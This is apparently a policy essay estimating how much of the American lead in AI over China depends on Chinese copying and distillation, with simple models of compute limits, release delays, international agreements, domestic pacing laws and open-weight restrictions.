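The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The larger adds the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. The total is close to the 13 months that the institute expects from the American advantage in compute alone, but this is weak confirmation because the institute calculated the 6.5 months as a share of that 13.

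The author suspects that the true benefit is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, and prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. For example, leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks that a program can mark). Sellers often offer the same materials to others months later for much less. A developer that waits might pay a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere. A ban on distillation would not affect this benefit, but if American developers bought fewer new materials, their followers would eventually have fewer to buy cheaply.

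The author adds two months for unreleased American models, which would put China more than 15 months behind without American help. That is a longer gap than the difference in compute can explain. The 13 to 14 month estimate is rough and could be wrong by several months in either direction.

Chinese developers would lose less without American help if they were better at using scarce chips, but the author doubts that they are, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that developers with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better methods. Developers with more chips can run more experiments. DeepSeek's low efficiency in the study by Mertens and colleagues also suggests that Chinese developers are not better at using scarce chips.

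### Limits on compute and on automated research

In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, the United States restricts its own developers, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. The author expects the United States to lose a substantial part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A developer that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its progress.

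The institute's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table shows what the lead would be if American developers gave up part of their compute once and both sides then grew at the same rate as before. The last two columns differ in whether copying recovers a fixed share of the lead or a fixed number of months.

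| Compute the American developers keep | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The bottom right entry is probably too pessimistic. A follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy, so copying should recover fewer months as the lead shrinks. But even in the more favourable column, the lead is only about three months if American developers keep a quarter of their compute.

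A limit on growth would be more costly than a single cut, because its effect accumulates. A lead of 13 months from a 16-fold advantage implies that the leaders' effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Suppose a limit reduced this to 6-fold while Chinese developers continued at 13-fold. In a year the Americans would make

12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 8.4 months

of progress at the old rate, and lose about 3.6 months of their lead. They would lose roughly the same again the next year, unless the followers slowed down as well.

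The effects of limits on automated research are harder to estimate. The relationship between compute and capability comes from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems can greatly speed up research, that relationship might underestimate how much a Chinese developer would gain by using them freely and how much an American developer would lose if forbidden to use them. Amodei wants to limit automated research because he thinks it is already speeding up progress. He cares about this limit most, but forecasts based on the old relationship are least reliable for it.

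### Longer delays before release

In the other scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer while they test them. The ChinaTalk article predicts that this would preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. If fast-following gains Chinese developers about six months, and American developers hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

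A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a Chinese developer can match an American model 13 months after it is finished by its own work, or seven months after its release by copying, whichever is sooner. If the American developer holds the model for *h* months, the Chinese developer matches it after

min(13, *h* + 7) months.

The next table also assumes that the Chinese developer publishes its model immediately.

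| Months the American developer holds the model | Months until the Chinese developer matches it | Chinese lag behind the released American model | Months until the public can get the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 months | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 months | 5 |
| 8 | 13 | 5 months | 8 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 month | 12 |
| 15 | 13 | China releases first | 13 |

When the holding time rises from two months to eight, the real lead grows from nine months to 13, but the lead that outsiders can measure shrinks from seven months to five. Officials who judged the policy by public test scores would think China was catching up and might abandon the policy even though it was working.

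The delay helps containment up to about 13 months, when the Chinese developer produces the capability without help. The limit might come sooner, because Chinese developers could still learn from older American models, and a longer delay gives thieves more time to steal the model before its release.

The leading developer that holds its model for the shortest time determines when rivals can start copying the capability. If Anthropic held a model for eight months and OpenAI sold an equally good one after two, Chinese developers could copy OpenAI's. Anthropic describes this kind of substitution in its account of Z.ai, which allegedly turned to other models when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Delaying one developer would therefore gain much less than imposing the same delay on all of them.

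Delaying release also does not slow recursive self-improvement, because the developer's staff can still use the private model to build the next one. Partly for this reason, the author suggests combining the two scenarios, so that delaying release makes up for some of the lead that developers would lose by limiting inputs.

### Whether a copy is a ceiling or a starting point

Both scenarios depend on the claim that followers lose the progress they can no longer get by copying. If the American leaders stopped completely, a Chinese developer seven months behind could still learn from their released models and reach the same level in about seven months. It might not overtake them until month 13 or 14 if it could then advance only through its own work, but it might do so soon after month seven if the copied abilities gave its own research a better start.

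Experiments on distillation support both possibilities. A student model doesn't normally surpass its teacher by imitation alone. But developers can improve a distilled model further with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's results suggest that this works much better when the starting model is good. No one knows how far such a developer could get with a sixteenth of the compute, because the leaders have never stopped releasing models for long enough to test it.

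The claim is weakest for programming, because customers still see a model's code and commands when the developer hides the model's reasoning. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have learned most from American models in programming and are closest to the frontier there. Models also need programming skill to automate AI research or attack computer systems. A slowdown could therefore erase the leaders' advantage in the most worrying skills even if they kept their general lead.

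Chinese developers also differ in how much they depend on American work. ByteDance has reportedly stopped distilling other companies' models. If so, it would lose less from a slowdown than a competitor that depends on them. For containment, the loss to the least dependent Chinese developer matters more than the average loss across all of them.

Calculations of this kind cannot establish what people would decide to do, even with better measurements of compute or test scores. The estimates describe how Chinese developers behaved in years when American developers were racing. If the Americans slowed down, China's government might treat it as an opportunity, and combine its developers' chips in one project or buy more of them from abroad. It might instead take the slowdown as a sign that the danger is real.

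American companies would probably lose sales if they held models back, though the author doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. A small shift in customers would be a large gain for them, but they would still need chips to serve the extra demand.

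### How large a lead is enough

Even if everyone accepted that the American lead would be 13 months without fast-following, the United States could still refuse to slow down because 13 months is too short. Qian reports that people in Washington told her the country should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

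People draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of the United States' lead in AI. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China," so every month counted. ChinaTalk starts from nearly the same number but concludes that the United States could regulate on its own.

Qian thinks the disagreement continues because people count other Chinese strengths, whether or not they help to build frontier models. Her examples include talent and data. Well-known researchers have returned to China from the United States, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Developers in both countries train mostly on the same web pages, only about 1.1 per cent of which are in Chinese, and China's large platforms keep their content from outsiders and from one another.

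Qian's evidence on talent leaves out people who never moved to the United States. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing share stay there. But a large supply of graduates would take years to change the balance, and the slowdowns under discussion last months. Qian's examples are sometimes incomplete, but she usefully distinguishes strengths that matter within that time from strengths that might matter eventually.

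Amodei's position is open to her objection because he wants the lead to be as large as possible and doesn't say how large would be enough. A government could answer the objection by committing in advance, for example, to require longer testing whenever an agreed index showed a lead of more than six months. The choice of index matters because, in the release-delay model, one that covered only public models would show a shrinking lead as soon as the policy took effect, and the government would then have to cancel the policy.

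Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, since 2018, technology firms have used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation and for government contracts. This history is a reason to ask anyone who says the lead is too small how large it would need to be, though it doesn't show that the race is imaginary.

### Agreement with China

Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objected that nobody could check whether China was complying, so an agreement would in practice slow down only the United States.

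The objection is strong against an agreement that relies on trust, but weaker against a limited slowdown that would leave the United States ahead even if China ignored it. By ChinaTalk's figures, American developers would keep their lead through a delay of a few months but lose it if the delay lasted two years.

Checking compliance is difficult because the rate at which AI improves itself leaves few outward signs. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to SALT, the US–Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where it is answering users' questions. The article suggests a better comparison is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries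 could not detect them from a distance.

By that reasoning, an agreement on AI should begin with limits on things inspectors can observe, such as the number of chips and a data centre's electricity use, though developers could get round such limits by using their chips more efficiently. Amodei's plan has four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause, and he doesn't expect the higher levels soon. The two governments have made a small start by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

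The New Indian Express also describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute mathematically modeled a race between two countries. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. According to the article, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply does not stop it.

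A simplified version helps to explain this result. Suppose a follower that sprints has a chance *s* of building a very powerful system. If it succeeds, it gains the prize *V* with probability *a* and suffers a catastrophe of cost *C* with probability *b*. Sprinting is worthwhile if

*s* × (*aV* − *bC*) > 0.

Taking away chips reduces *s* but cannot change whether the part in brackets is positive. Evidence that the danger is greater than the follower believed can change it by raising *b* or *C*, so the model suggests that giving Beijing evidence about incidents could have this effect. Chip controls could still make a sprint slower and less likely to succeed, and they might discourage it altogether if sprinting also had a fixed cost.

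China's leaders may be less willing to believe American warnings about AI when the people giving them also argue for widening the American lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

### Rules for every American developer

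A law covering all developers in the United States needs no foreign agreement, and it prevents customers and copiers from moving to another American company. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit the speed of progress and prevent fully automated self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily begun some of these steps, including delaying its next model, and hopes to formalize them over time.

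Amodei still rejects stopping AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely. The newsletter thezvi argues that the American lead does more to address the worry about China than he acknowledges, and calls on him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he wouldn't, China is not his main reason for rejecting a pause.

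Amodei has an interest in the outcome. A law that slowed every American developer would keep Anthropic's rivals from overtaking it while it was being careful, and tighter chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors. But he also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law, both of which would be inconvenient for Anthropic.

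Limiting the speed of AI development also requires a way to measure progress. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* points out that the September essay set no timetable, no limit on compute and no common measure of how much each company should slow down. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this measure could help pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Base models have only been pretrained, so a limit based on their perplexity would miss the gains from later reinforcement learning.

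Evaluators inside the companies could learn more than they could from any single number. But according to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. thezvi also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company determined to satisfy the wording of the law while ignoring its purpose.

### Limits on open weights

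A domestic law could also bar developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that American officials have been considering restrictions on open models. Leicht expects that, if nobody intervenes, open models running on ordinary consumer hardware will eventually pose today's most serious risks.

An American ban would leave the strongest open-weight models available, because they are Chinese, and might help them spread. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry that cheap Chinese models are a security risk and could establish Chinese standards around the world. If American developers stopped releasing open-weight models, users who wanted to run their own model would have fewer alternatives to Chinese ones.

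Beijing could restrict Chinese models more effectively than Washington can, and has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to them. Even without agreeing with the United States about safety, it might close its best models if it came to see them as strategic assets, just as the United States restricts chips. Chinese developers that lack the chips to serve foreign customers themselves would have reason to resist such limits.

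Requiring a longer delay before publication than the two weeks Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 would be less drastic than a ban. It would give defenders more time and still let researchers and small companies get the model eventually.

Leicht worries that governments will restrict too much. He thinks states will inevitably take more control of AI because the security risks are real, but warns that this could leave the strongest systems with intelligence agencies and political appointees. He wants security measures that spread some of the power to others. Supporters of containment also have to consider who would hold the capability.

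### Preparing defences before a capability spreads

If Chinese developers match American models within months and publish the weights, the public will eventually get most capabilities whatever the United States does to a single developer. 80,000 Hours advises people to expect whatever worries them about the best American models to arrive from China about six months later, and people can prepare for that date whether or not anyone controls the developers.

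The US government has begun to plan for computer security on this basis. In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity on 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said they expect these capabilities to reach criminals and foreign adversaries. According to thezvi, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods that even quantum computers should be unable to break. The work has to begin early because someone can record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the old methods.

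Early access for defenders and a delayed release work better together. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of flaw in important systems, and that defenders with early access repair half of the remaining flaws every four months. If the developer holds the model back for two months, about 71 per cent of the flaws remain at release, compared with 25 per cent if it waits eight months. But if defenders get the model only when everyone else does, all the flaws remain at release, however long the developer has waited.
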